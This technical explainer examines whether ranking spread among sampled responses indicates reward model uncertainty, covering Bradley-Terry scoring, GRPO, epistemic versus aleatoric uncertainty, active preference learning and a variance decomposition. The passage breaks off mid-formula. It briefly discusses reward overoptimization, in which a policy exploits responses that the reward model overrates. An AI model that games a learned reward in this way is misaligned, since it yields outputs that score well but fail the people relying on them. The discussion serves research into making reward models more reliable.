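# Does ranking spread among sampled responses measure reward model uncertainty?

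## What are reward model uncertainty and ranking spread?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the method's appeal to problems with hand-written reward functions, which tend to contain loopholes that a learning system then exploits. RLHF instead takes the goal from human judgments, which the reward model turns into scores. Developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy.

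A reward model's scores are estimates from limited data, and anyone who relies on them would like to know where they are unreliable. One check that takes little compute is to sample several responses to the same prompt, score them all, and see how far apart the scores are, which is called the ranking spread. Whether we can learn anything about the reward model's uncertainty from this spread depends on what the scores mean.

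### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Annotators see a prompt and two responses and choose the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small component that produces a single score, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y.

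A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. In the Bradley-Terry model each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks the first of two items is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the short derivation that follows: write each strength as e raised to the item's score, divide top and bottom by the first strength, and the result is

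p(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the sigmoid is the reward margin. A margin of 0 predicts an even split between the two responses, a margin of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the first, and a margin of 3 predicts 95%. Inverting the formula gives an estimate of the margin from observed choices. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, the best-fitting margin is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

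Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The slope of this loss pushes the two scores in each comparison apart with a strength equal to the probability that the model assigns to the rejected response. The push is 0.05 when the model assigns the chosen response a probability of 95%, and 0.5 when it assigns both responses equal probability.

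The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, and the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt without changing the fit. A score of 4 on a tax question and a score of 1 on a poem therefore do not show that the tax answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a raw score as an absolute utility for this reason. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the margins between them. This favors ranking spread, since it uses the part of the score that comparisons can determine.

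The data constrain the size of the margins, since doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88% and worsen the fit. But the margins also depend on how consistently the annotators choose. Liu and colleagues review models that give annotators a reliability parameter β, so that the probability becomes sigmoid(β(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))). A standard reward model has no separate β, so its scores include the effect of annotator reliability. Careless annotators therefore lead to smaller fitted margins, even when the responses differ just as much in quality.

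### Scoring several responses at once

Suppose a policy writes five responses to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0 and −1.5. Developers use such a set in two main ways.

Best-of-n sampling, also called sample-and-rank, returns the response with the highest score and discards the rest. Here n is 5 and the user sees the response that scored 2.0. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the method as a trade of computation for reward, since a larger n raises the expected top score but requires generating more responses.

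GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses the whole set to train the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, sampled 64 responses per question and standardized the scores within each group:

advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The five scores above have a mean of 0.5 and become advantages of roughly 1.22, 0.82, 0, −0.41 and −1.63. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant for the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the spread, so the advantages would be the same if all five scores were a hundred times closer together.

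Ranking spread is the quantity that GRPO divides away. It has several common forms, which give quite different numbers for the same five scores.

| Form of ranking spread | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2.0 − (−1.5) | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation | square root of the mean squared distance from 0.5 | 1.22 |
| Top-two gap | 2.0 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Best-worst gap | score of the first-ranked response minus score of the last-ranked | 3.5 |

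The range and the best-worst gap are the same number whenever the ranking comes from the reward model's own scores. The name "best-worst gap" is common in pipelines that turn the top and bottom responses into a training pair, where the gap is the pair's reward margin. Some software divides by n − 1 to compute the standard deviation, which gives 1.37 here. The top-two gap can be small while every other measure is large. In this set, for example, the best response should beat the worst in 97% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula, but should beat the runner-up in only 62%.

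All of these estimate, from a sample, how much one reward model's scores vary across the responses the policy might write to the prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) calls the variance of the scores over all those possible responses the reward variance, and proves that the same reward model can produce a high variance with one policy and a low one with another. Spread therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

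Both uses of the scores risk reward overoptimization, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define as the regime in which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced it under controlled conditions, using a large reward model in place of human judges. It happens because selecting the highest-scoring responses favors those the reward model overrates as well as those that are good, and a harder search finds more of the overrated ones. Reward model uncertainty is of interest because a reliable estimate of it could warn developers which scores are likely to be wrong and help them spend their budget for human labels on the comparisons that teach the model most.

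### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) divides uncertainty about an outcome into epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates the difference with an unfamiliar coin. After a few flips, we don't know whether the coin is biased, but a thousand flips would largely settle that. Even if we knew the coin was fair, we still couldn't predict the next flip.

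A topic missing from the training data is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty for a reward model. If none of the training comparisons cover the law of marine salvage, for example, many scoring functions will fit those comparisons equally well but differ in their predictions of which of two salvage answers people would prefer. A few hundred comparisons on the subject would rule out most of those functions.

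Aleatoric uncertainty appears when people split evenly. For example, half of all annotators might prefer a correct explanation of why the sky is blue written as a plain paragraph, and the other half a correct explanation written as a bulleted list. Ten thousand more labels would only measure the split more precisely. Such splits often reflect more than inattention. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements in the preference datasets they examined to underspecified tasks, response style and similar causes. How much of the uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the model's input. A reward model given some information about the annotator could predict part of the split, and Liu and colleagues describe personalized models built on that idea.

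The two kinds of uncertainty add up exactly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, applies a standard decomposition to preference labels. Let p be the predicted chance that an annotator picks the first response, and let p vary over the plausible reward models, meaning those that fit the comparison data about equally well. Then

total variance of the choice = variance of p across plausible models + average of p(1 − p) across plausible models.

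The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. For the two explanations of the blue sky, every plausible model gives p = 0.5, so the epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term is 0.25. If half the plausible models give 0.9 for the salvage question and the other half give 0.1, the epistemic term is 0.16 and the aleatoric term is 0.09. Both pairs have an average prediction of 50% and a total of 0.25, but new labels would help greatly with the salvage pair and hardly at all with the blue sky pair.

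Most developers, though, train one model instead of averaging over plausible ones. On the salvage question, that model would predict either 90% or 10%, a margin of about 2.2 in one direction or the other. Its scores would be far apart even though it had no data on the subject.

### Two directions of variation

The scores for a single prompt can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each sampled response and a row for each plausible reward model. Ranking spread is how much one model's scores vary across its row. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the scores for the same responses vary down the columns, from one plausible model to another.

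The table below simplifies this to two responses per prompt, with invented numbers. Each entry is the reward margin between the two responses, and its absolute value is the spread. Model 1 is the one in use, and models 2 and 3 fit the same comparisons just as well.

| Prompt | Margin, model 1 | Margin, model 2 | Margin, model 3 | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic, clear favorite | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
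| Unfamiliar topic | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Familiar topic, people split evenly | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Another unfamiliar topic | 0.1 | 2.6 | −2.4 | 2.5 |

Someone who has only model 1 sees the same spread in the first two rows, so they cannot tell the settled case from the open one. The last two rows look alike for the same reason. Distinguishing the rows in each pair requires the other columns.

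The table lists margins rather than raw scores because two reward models can differ by a constant on every response to a prompt and still rank the responses identically. *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that keeps each model's scores centered near zero, since these constants can otherwise inflate the apparent disagreement.

To measure epistemic uncertainty directly, researchers vary the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, measures epistemic uncertainty as the standard deviation across an ensemble of separately parameterized value networks, and aleatoric uncertainty from repeated human ratings of the same action. *RewardUQ* likewise puts methods based on the reward margin in a separate category, because they address uncertainty about the preference "without modeling the uncertainty about the true reward".

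This arithmetic doesn't rule out a correlation between ranking spread and uncertainty in practice. A reward model might give responses similar scores when a topic is unfamiliar. A narrow spread would then occur on prompts with little training data, as well as on prompts where people disagree. Or the model might score unfamiliar responses erratically, and a wide spread would then be the sign of uncertainty. The definitions are consistent with either pattern, or with no correlation at all.

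For a prompt x and a fixed set of sampled responses, let s(x) be the ranking spread under the one trained reward model. Let u(x) be the standard deviation of the reward margins across plausible reward models, averaged over pairs of those responses. The question is whether, over the prompts a policy receives in use, s(x) predicts u(x), positively or negatively, well enough to replace it when someone decides which comparisons to collect or which scores to distrust.

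## How has spread been used as a sign of uncertainty?

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that a standard reward model gives no indication of how reliable its scores are. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three 8-billion-parameter reward models with different random seeds and measured how much the scores differed. Ranking spread takes much less compute because it needs only one model and no retraining, and anyone who runs best-of-n sampling or GRPO has already computed the scores.

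Researchers interpret spread in conflicting ways. Suppose a reward model scores two responses 3 and 0. Some researchers would take this gap as a sign of certainty, since the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the first response 95% of the time. Others would take it as a sign of uncertainty, since the scores for the prompt vary widely. With only two responses, the margin and the range are the same number, so these interpretations contradict each other. Researchers who agree that a large margin means certainty still disagree about which pairs annotators should label.

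| Version | Interpretation | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | The model is unsure which response people prefer | Label these pairs, or send them to a better judge |
| Large margin | The model is certain, and may be wrong | Label these pairs to correct confident errors |
| Wide variation among samples | The model is unsure | Train on these prompts, or label them |

### Small margins as doubt

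The entropy of the predicted choice, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), peaks at 0.69 when the margin is 0 and falls to 0.19 at a margin of 3. Active learning, the practice of choosing which examples to label, often favors those with the highest entropy. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies this idea to reward models, on the grounds that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative to label. Its algorithms improved on baselines in reward model accuracy and best-of-n sampling.

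A near-tie can still be a poor choice for labeling. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain why with Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation narrows down a model's parameters. Take a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. In the simplest case, with one feature, a comparison contributes

information = (difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p).

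The margin determines only the second factor, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. If two responses differ by a single comma, the margin is close to 0 and the second factor is near its maximum, but the first factor is almost 0, so a label would teach the model almost nothing. Pairs with very large margins are also uninformative, because the second factor is close to 0. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairs with moderate reward differences and varied features.

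One study compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using responses from three language models and annotations from open-source reward models instead of humans. The two rules based on Fisher information did better than choosing either the smallest or the largest margins.

The margin also does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a method for pairwise reward models that uses the predicted log-odds of the choice as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty and adds a separate measure of distance to the training data for epistemic uncertainty.

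Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested using small score margins to decide when to get a second opinion. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. For the quarter of prompts where its top two scores were closest, Landesberg replaced GPT-5's choice with the response that reference labels favored. The chosen responses had an average quality of 0.796, compared with 0.795 when the quarter was picked at random and 0.834 for the best possible quarter.

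This was a weak test of the margin, because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and the top two were tied on 99% of prompts. In a smaller trial with 500 prompts, Landesberg had GPT-5 score every response five times. The standard deviation of those scores correlated at 0.26 with the benefit of a second opinion, while the margin correlated at 0.01. Repeated scoring measures how much the score varies for a fixed response, which ranking spread does not measure.

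### Large margins as confident errors

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, chose the largest margins instead. They worked with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β ln(probability of y under the current policy / probability of y under the starting policy).

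They set β to 0.2. If training triples the probability of one response and halves that of another, the implicit rewards are 0.22 and −0.14, a margin of 0.36. Their procedure repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts at random (4,000 in one task and 2,048 in the other).
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score each pair by |r̂(x, y1) − r̂(x, y2)| and keep the 128 pairs with the highest scores.
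4. Ask an annotator, in this case GPT-4, which response in each pair is better.
5. Reset the policy to its starting weights, train it on all the labels collected so far, and return to step 1 until the labeling budget runs out.

Muldrew and colleagues call the score in step 3 the certainty of the preference model. They expected some of the certain rankings to be wrong. They expected the policy to learn the most from those errors because the DPO gradient weights each pair by w, the probability that the model gave to the rejected response. The gradient of the reward model's loss weights pairs in the same way. With a margin of 3, w is 0.95 if the model ranked the pair wrongly and 0.05 if it ranked the pair correctly. With a margin of 0, w is 0.5 either way.

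Whether large-margin pairs are the better choice therefore depends on how often their rankings are wrong. If the annotator reverses a fraction q of the rankings with a margin of 3, the average weight of those pairs is 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q), which exceeds 0.5 only when q is above one half. For a well-calibrated model, q would be 0.05 and the average weight about 0.09. Large-margin pairs could still produce larger updates, because the gradient also depends on how differently parameter changes affect the two responses. Muldrew and colleagues make their argument specifically about early training, when the implicit rankings are often wrong.

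They also tried selecting prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses. They estimated this entropy from eight samples as the average of −log p(y | x), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many texts. They then combined the two methods by starting with four or eight times as many prompts, keeping those with the highest entropy, and choosing pairs by margin.

The two tasks were completing film reviews in a positive tone, with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, and summarizing Reddit posts, with an 805-million-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts, and the team repeated each run with nine random seeds. The table gives average win rates against the starting model for reviews and against human summaries for Reddit posts.

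| Task and labels used | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

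Selecting by margin raised the average win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points over random selection. The selection rules barely differed at 128 labels, where the margin could not help because the current and starting policies are identical before any training. Every implicit reward is then β ln 1 = 0, so every margin is 0. At that stage, a margin of 0 means that the policy has learned nothing about the annotator's preferences. Later in training, it can also mean that the policy has learned from many labels that two responses are equally good.

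The gain shows that large-margin pairs were more useful training data than random pairs in these two tasks, but not that the margin measures certainty. Muldrew and colleagues found many confidently wrong rankings among the pairs they selected, but any errors in those pairs would be confident ones because the rule selects large margins. Testing whether the margin measures certainty would require comparing the error rate at each margin with the rate the model predicts. The team left explicit modeling of epistemic uncertainty to future work.

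The margin and entropy rules are still used as baselines, for example in *CoAct* (2026), but the gain did not carry over to newer models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the combined rule on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It helped the least stable model, Gemma-2B, when they trained it for harmlessness. The model's average score on general benchmarks hardly changed with the combined rule, but fell by about 10 or 12 points with random selection, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed.

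Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used the same implicit reward to support a seemingly opposite rule. They kept the already labeled pairs with the smallest gap between the chosen and rejected responses, treating a small gap as a sign of uncertainty. Training on the selected 10% of the data beat training on all of it in more than 67.5% of cases.

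However, they ranked pairs by the signed gap, so a gap of −3, where the model confidently prefers the rejected response, comes ahead of a gap of 0. This puts the confident errors that Muldrew and colleagues were looking for first. Muldrew and colleagues used a different rule because they had to select pairs before labeling them, and without labels a confident error looks the same as a confident success.

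Some researchers favor large gaps for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) selects pairs whose responses differ widely in probability under a reference model, as clearer examples of a preference. ActiveUltraFeedback, a pipeline for collecting preference data, also includes selection by large predicted quality gaps.

### Wide variation as doubt

The third version treats variation in the scores or answers across several samples for one prompt as a sign of uncertainty.

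Scores often vary in training on problems with checkable answers. In the training method described in *VCRL* (2025), the policy attempts each problem 16 times and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The variance of the rewards is 0 when all attempts succeed or all fail, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when eight succeed. The method favors high-variance problems because, according to the paper, high variance "indicates maximum uncertainty" and marks the limit of the model's ability.

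*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) likewise treats the standard deviation of rewards within a training batch as "a proxy for model confidence". The standard deviation fell from about 1.8 to 0.6 on grade-school mathematics as the models settled on correct solutions. On harder problems it stayed high for the smaller models, which the paper interprets as guessing. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026) also favors points in a solution where outcomes vary, because the policy is "still uncertain" there.

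The uncertainty in these cases is about what the policy will do. If it solves a problem in eight of 16 attempts, we can't predict whether the next attempt will succeed, even though a program can check every answer without error. The variance doesn't measure errors in the scoring. If a learned reward model replaces the program, scores could vary widely because the policy wrote some good responses and some bad ones, and the reward model can easily tell them apart.

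In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) treat wide variation as a sign of confident preferences. They sample several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the probability that one response in each pair is preferred to the other, and compute the variance of those probabilities. They count each pair in both orders, so the average is always 0.5 and a high variance means that many probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In one of their examples, a request for help with hacking a computer, the responses range from refusal to full compliance and the preferences are strong.

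Guo and colleagues select high-variance prompts because they proved that low variance limits the size of the DPO gradient. With human labels from the UltraFeedback dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a similar result for GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k)) / G, and the update equals this standard deviation times a contrast between the correct and incorrect answers. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) also attributes the popularity of reward variance to this contrast, since a group with identical rewards gives no reason to favor one response over another. High-variance prompts can therefore improve training even if the variance does not reflect any uncertainty.

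Variation in the answers is separate from ranking spread. Suppose a policy is asked for the capital of Australia five times and answers Canberra three times and Sydney twice. A reward model that responds mainly to fluency might score all five answers at 2.0, so the ranking spread would be 0 even though the answers name different cities. If all five answers were Canberra but differed in tone and layout, the same reward model might give scores from 0 to 3.

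Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that some methods use disagreement among a model's responses as a proxy for uncertainty to decide what to label. The entropy step of Muldrew and colleagues is a method of this kind. Their combined rule treats variation in the policy's text as a sign of uncertainty and a wide gap between implicit rewards as a sign of certainty.

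Selecting training problems by the policy's uncertainty has had mixed results. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 10% of a set of mathematics problems. When they chose the problems whose solutions were least probable under the model, it reached 30.8% accuracy, compared with 31.0% when they chose problems at random. They traced the failure to improve on random selection to correct but improbable solutions, which produced very large and unstable gradients.

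*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) argues that agreement among a model's answers can also be misleading in R-Zero. In this system, one model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. If a fraction p of the answers agree with the most common answer, the Challenger receives a reward of min(p, 1 − p). The reward is highest when half the answers agree and falls to 0 when all of them do. R-Zero uses the most common answer as its training label, but even unanimous answers can be wrong. The accuracy of those labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

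Selvendran and Zhang added a second reward for disagreement between solvers, using one Qwen model at two sampling temperatures and a smaller Llama model. If both versions of the Qwen model always give one answer and the Llama model always gives another, no solver's answers vary, but the disagreement reward is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward can therefore detect when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which repeated sampling from that model misses. After one round of training on the new questions, the Solver's average score on competition mathematics rose by only 1.34 percentage points over R-Zero, and its score on grade-school problems fell by 0.6.

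## What does ranking spread measure mathematically?

A single reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt can be far apart because the responses differ in quality, or because the model is wrong about how much they differ. Ranking spread combines both effects, so some researchers can treat a wide spread as a sign of confidence and others as a sign of uncertainty. An identity from probability theory shows how much each effect contributes.

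### Splitting the variance

In the earlier table of scores for one prompt, each row is a plausible reward model θ, each column is a sampled response y, and each entry is a score r. E_θ and Var_θ denote the average and variance over models, and E_y and Var_y denote the average and variance over responses.

By the law of total variance, the variance of all the entries equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. We can group the entries by row or by column:

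total variance = E_θ[Var_y r] + Var_θ(E_y r) (grouped by model)

total variance = E_y[Var_θ r] + Var_y(E_θ r) (grouped by response)

Both lines describe the same table, so their right-hand sides are equal. Rearranging them gives

E_θ[Var_y r] = Var_y(E_θ r) + E_y[Var_θ r] − Var_θ(E_y r).

The left side is the ranking spread, expressed as a variance and averaged over the plausible models. The terms on the right have the following meanings:

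- Var_y(E_θ r) is the variance among the responses after averaging each response's score over the models. It reflects real differences in predicted quality.
- E_y[Var_θ r] is the uncertainty about single scores, meaning how much the models differ on one response, averaged over the responses.
- Var_θ(E_y r) is the uncertainty that all the responses share, which arises when some models score everything higher than others do.

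The identity subtracts the uncertainty shared by all responses, which has no effect on margins. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0, 2 and 4, a second scores them 5, 7 and 9, and a third scores them −5, −3 and −1. The variance across models is 16.7 for each response's score and also for the average score, so the two terms cancel. Every model has a spread of 2.67, and the margin between any two responses is the same in all three.

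Ignoring this cancellation can exaggerate uncertainty. The methods that *RewardUQ* compares give each response an interval around its score. The largest plausible margin between two responses is then the upper end of one interval minus the lower end of the other. In the example, each score has a standard deviation of 5 if we divide by one less than the number of models. If each interval extends one standard deviation either side of the score, the margin between the third and first responses could be anywhere from −6 to 14, although it is 4 under every model.

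The last two terms of the identity combine into a single quantity:

E_y[Var_θ r] − Var_θ(E_y r) = ½ × average of Var_θ(r(y) − r(y′)) over all pairs of responses,

where the pairs include each response with itself. This is the epistemic part of the spread. It measures how much plausible models disagree about the margins, and it is the squared counterpart of u(x), the quantity that spread would have to predict.

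A developer usually has only one trained model, and so only one row of the table. If that model is a random draw from the plausible models, its expected spread includes the quality differences and the epistemic part. A variance of 4 could come from either one alone or from any mixture of the two, and the developer cannot tell which from one row. With several models, the developer can estimate the epistemic part by averaging their individual variances and subtracting the variance of their averaged scores.

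The trained model might also lie near the center of the plausible models, with scores close to their averages. Its spread is then just Var_y(E_θ r), which omits the epistemic part. Even a wide spread then does not reflect how much the plausible models' scores differ for the same response.

### Two counterexamples

The table below gives invented scores for two prompts. The variances divide by the number of responses, as the identity requires.

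| Prompt and model | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, all three models | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Prompt 2, deployed model | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.007 |
| Prompt 2, second model | 0 | 3 | −3 | 6 | 6 |
| Prompt 2, third model | 0 | −3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

On prompt 1, the range is 4 and the disagreement between models is zero. The identity becomes 2.67 = 2.67 + 0 − 0, so the whole spread consists of quality differences.

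On prompt 2, the deployed model's range is only 0.2, but the other two models rank the responses in opposite orders. The second model predicts that 95% of people would prefer response 2 to response 1, the third predicts 5%, and the deployed model predicts 52%. The margin between these responses has a standard deviation of about 3 across the models. To two decimal places, the identity is 4.00 = 0.00 + 4.00 − 0, so the average spread is entirely epistemic. Almost none of that spread appears in the deployed model's row.

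A developer who labels the prompts with the widest spread would choose prompt 1, where new comparisons would not resolve any uncertainty. Labeling the prompts with the narrowest spread would include prompt 2, but also any prompt where all three models predict that people have no clear preference.

### When spread and uncertainty should correlate

These examples rule out a general law relating spread to uncertainty, but the two could still correlate over the prompts a policy receives. Whether they do depends on how the responses differ in the features the reward model uses.

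Take a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of two features. The first appears in thousands of training comparisons, and its weight is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 across plausible models. The second is rare in the training data, and its weight is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors in the two weights are independent, then for responses that differ by a in the first feature and b in the second,

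expected margin = 2a + 0.5b

standard deviation of the margin = √(0.01a² + 4b²).

| Difference in common feature | Difference in rare feature | Expected margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In the first three rows, the responses move farther apart in the same direction, and the margin and its uncertainty grow in proportion. A prompt set could show this pattern if it mixed arithmetic questions, which the policy answers nearly the same way every time, with story requests, which it answers in many different ways. Spread would then correlate with uncertainty because both depend on how different the responses are.

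The last two rows reverse the pattern. The responses are equally far apart in both rows, but they differ in a common feature in one and a rare feature in the other. The rare feature produces the smaller margin, which is also the more uncertain one. Training can produce this systematically because penalties on large weights keep a rare feature's weight near 0 until there is enough data to move it. Prompts with little relevant training data would then tend to have a narrow spread.

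The correlation in a real set of prompts could therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on whether the prompts differ mainly in how far apart their responses are or in how well the training data covers the differences between those responses.

### Sample count, temperature and scale

Spread also changes with settings that have nothing to do with what the reward model has learned.

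The range usually grows with the number of samples, because a larger sample is more likely to include extreme scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range for a given sample size is a constant number of standard deviations, called d2. Manufacturers use d2 to monitor variation in production. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* lists its values along with those of d3, the standard deviation of the range in the same units.

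| Samples | Expected range | Standard deviation of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.75 |

Going from 4 samples to 16 widens the expected range by 72%, even when the prompt, policy and reward model stay the same. The range is also noisy. With 4 samples, its standard deviation is 43% of its average, so two prompts with identical score distributions will often have quite different ranges. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) notes that statisticians seldom use the range outside production charts because of its poor statistical properties.

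The normal distribution is a reasonable first approximation for reward scores. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, plotted the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts and found them roughly normal, though they note that scores are often skewed or clustered. They estimate the expected gap between the best and worst of n responses as 2σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This formula is meant for large n, and for 16 samples it gives 4.71σ, a third more than the tabulated value for a normal distribution.

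They also tested whether the wider gaps from larger samples made better training pairs. They sampled responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The model's win rate, adjusted for response length, was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The extra width at 400 samples came from outliers that made the training worse, and replacing the lowest-scoring response with one about two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate to 49.1%.

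The standard deviation depends less on sample size, but dividing by n makes it too small on average for small samples. The expected variance is then (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or half of it for two samples. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports the share of total reward variance that lies within groups of responses to the same prompt. For medical questions scored by rubric points, the share was 9.2% with 2 responses per group, 15.7% with 8 and 17.3% with 32. If the true share were 18%, dividing by n would give about 9%, 16% and 17%, so this alone could explain nearly all of the increase.

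Sampling temperature controls how varied the policy's responses are. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) explains that temperature T replaces each next-token probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the less likely token's probability falls to 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.33 at a temperature of 2. Near a temperature of 0, the policy writes the same response every time, so the spread is 0 even if the reward model has learned little about the topic.

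*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) measured the effect of sampling temperature on the scores of a policy trained with GRPO to answer multi-step questions. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 left the average score of a single response at 0.735, but the expected best score among 30 responses rose from 0.767 to 0.788. The gap between the two therefore grew from 0.032 to 0.053, although the reward function stayed the same.

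Raising the temperature does not always widen the spread. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a low temperature can produce a group of solutions that are very similar or all correct, while one that is too high can produce a group with only wrong answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the spread is 0 when the answers are all correct or all wrong.

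Training the policy has a similar effect. *Vector Policy Optimization* scores each response on several rewards. GRPO training reduced the share of three-response groups with more than one combination of rewards from 45.4% to 10.8%. A developer monitoring spread during such a run could mistake the policy's loss of variety for a drop in reward model uncertainty.

The simplest influence on spread is the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by a positive constant c multiplies the range and standard deviation by c and the variance by c². This does not change which prompts have the widest spread under one reward model, but it affects comparisons between models. A range of 3 might be wide for one model and narrow for another, so researchers put the scores on a common scale before comparing spreads.

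### Reward variance and the speed of training

Ranking spread does estimate something useful. It indicates how much a reward model can teach a particular policy through reinforcement learning.

In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the size of the gradient of the expected reward for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the responses and on how strongly the parameters affect the policy's outputs. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The limit holds even if the policy's average reward is far below the best possible.

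The reason lies in the formula for the gradient:

gradient = average over responses of (r(y) − average reward) × gradient of log π(y),

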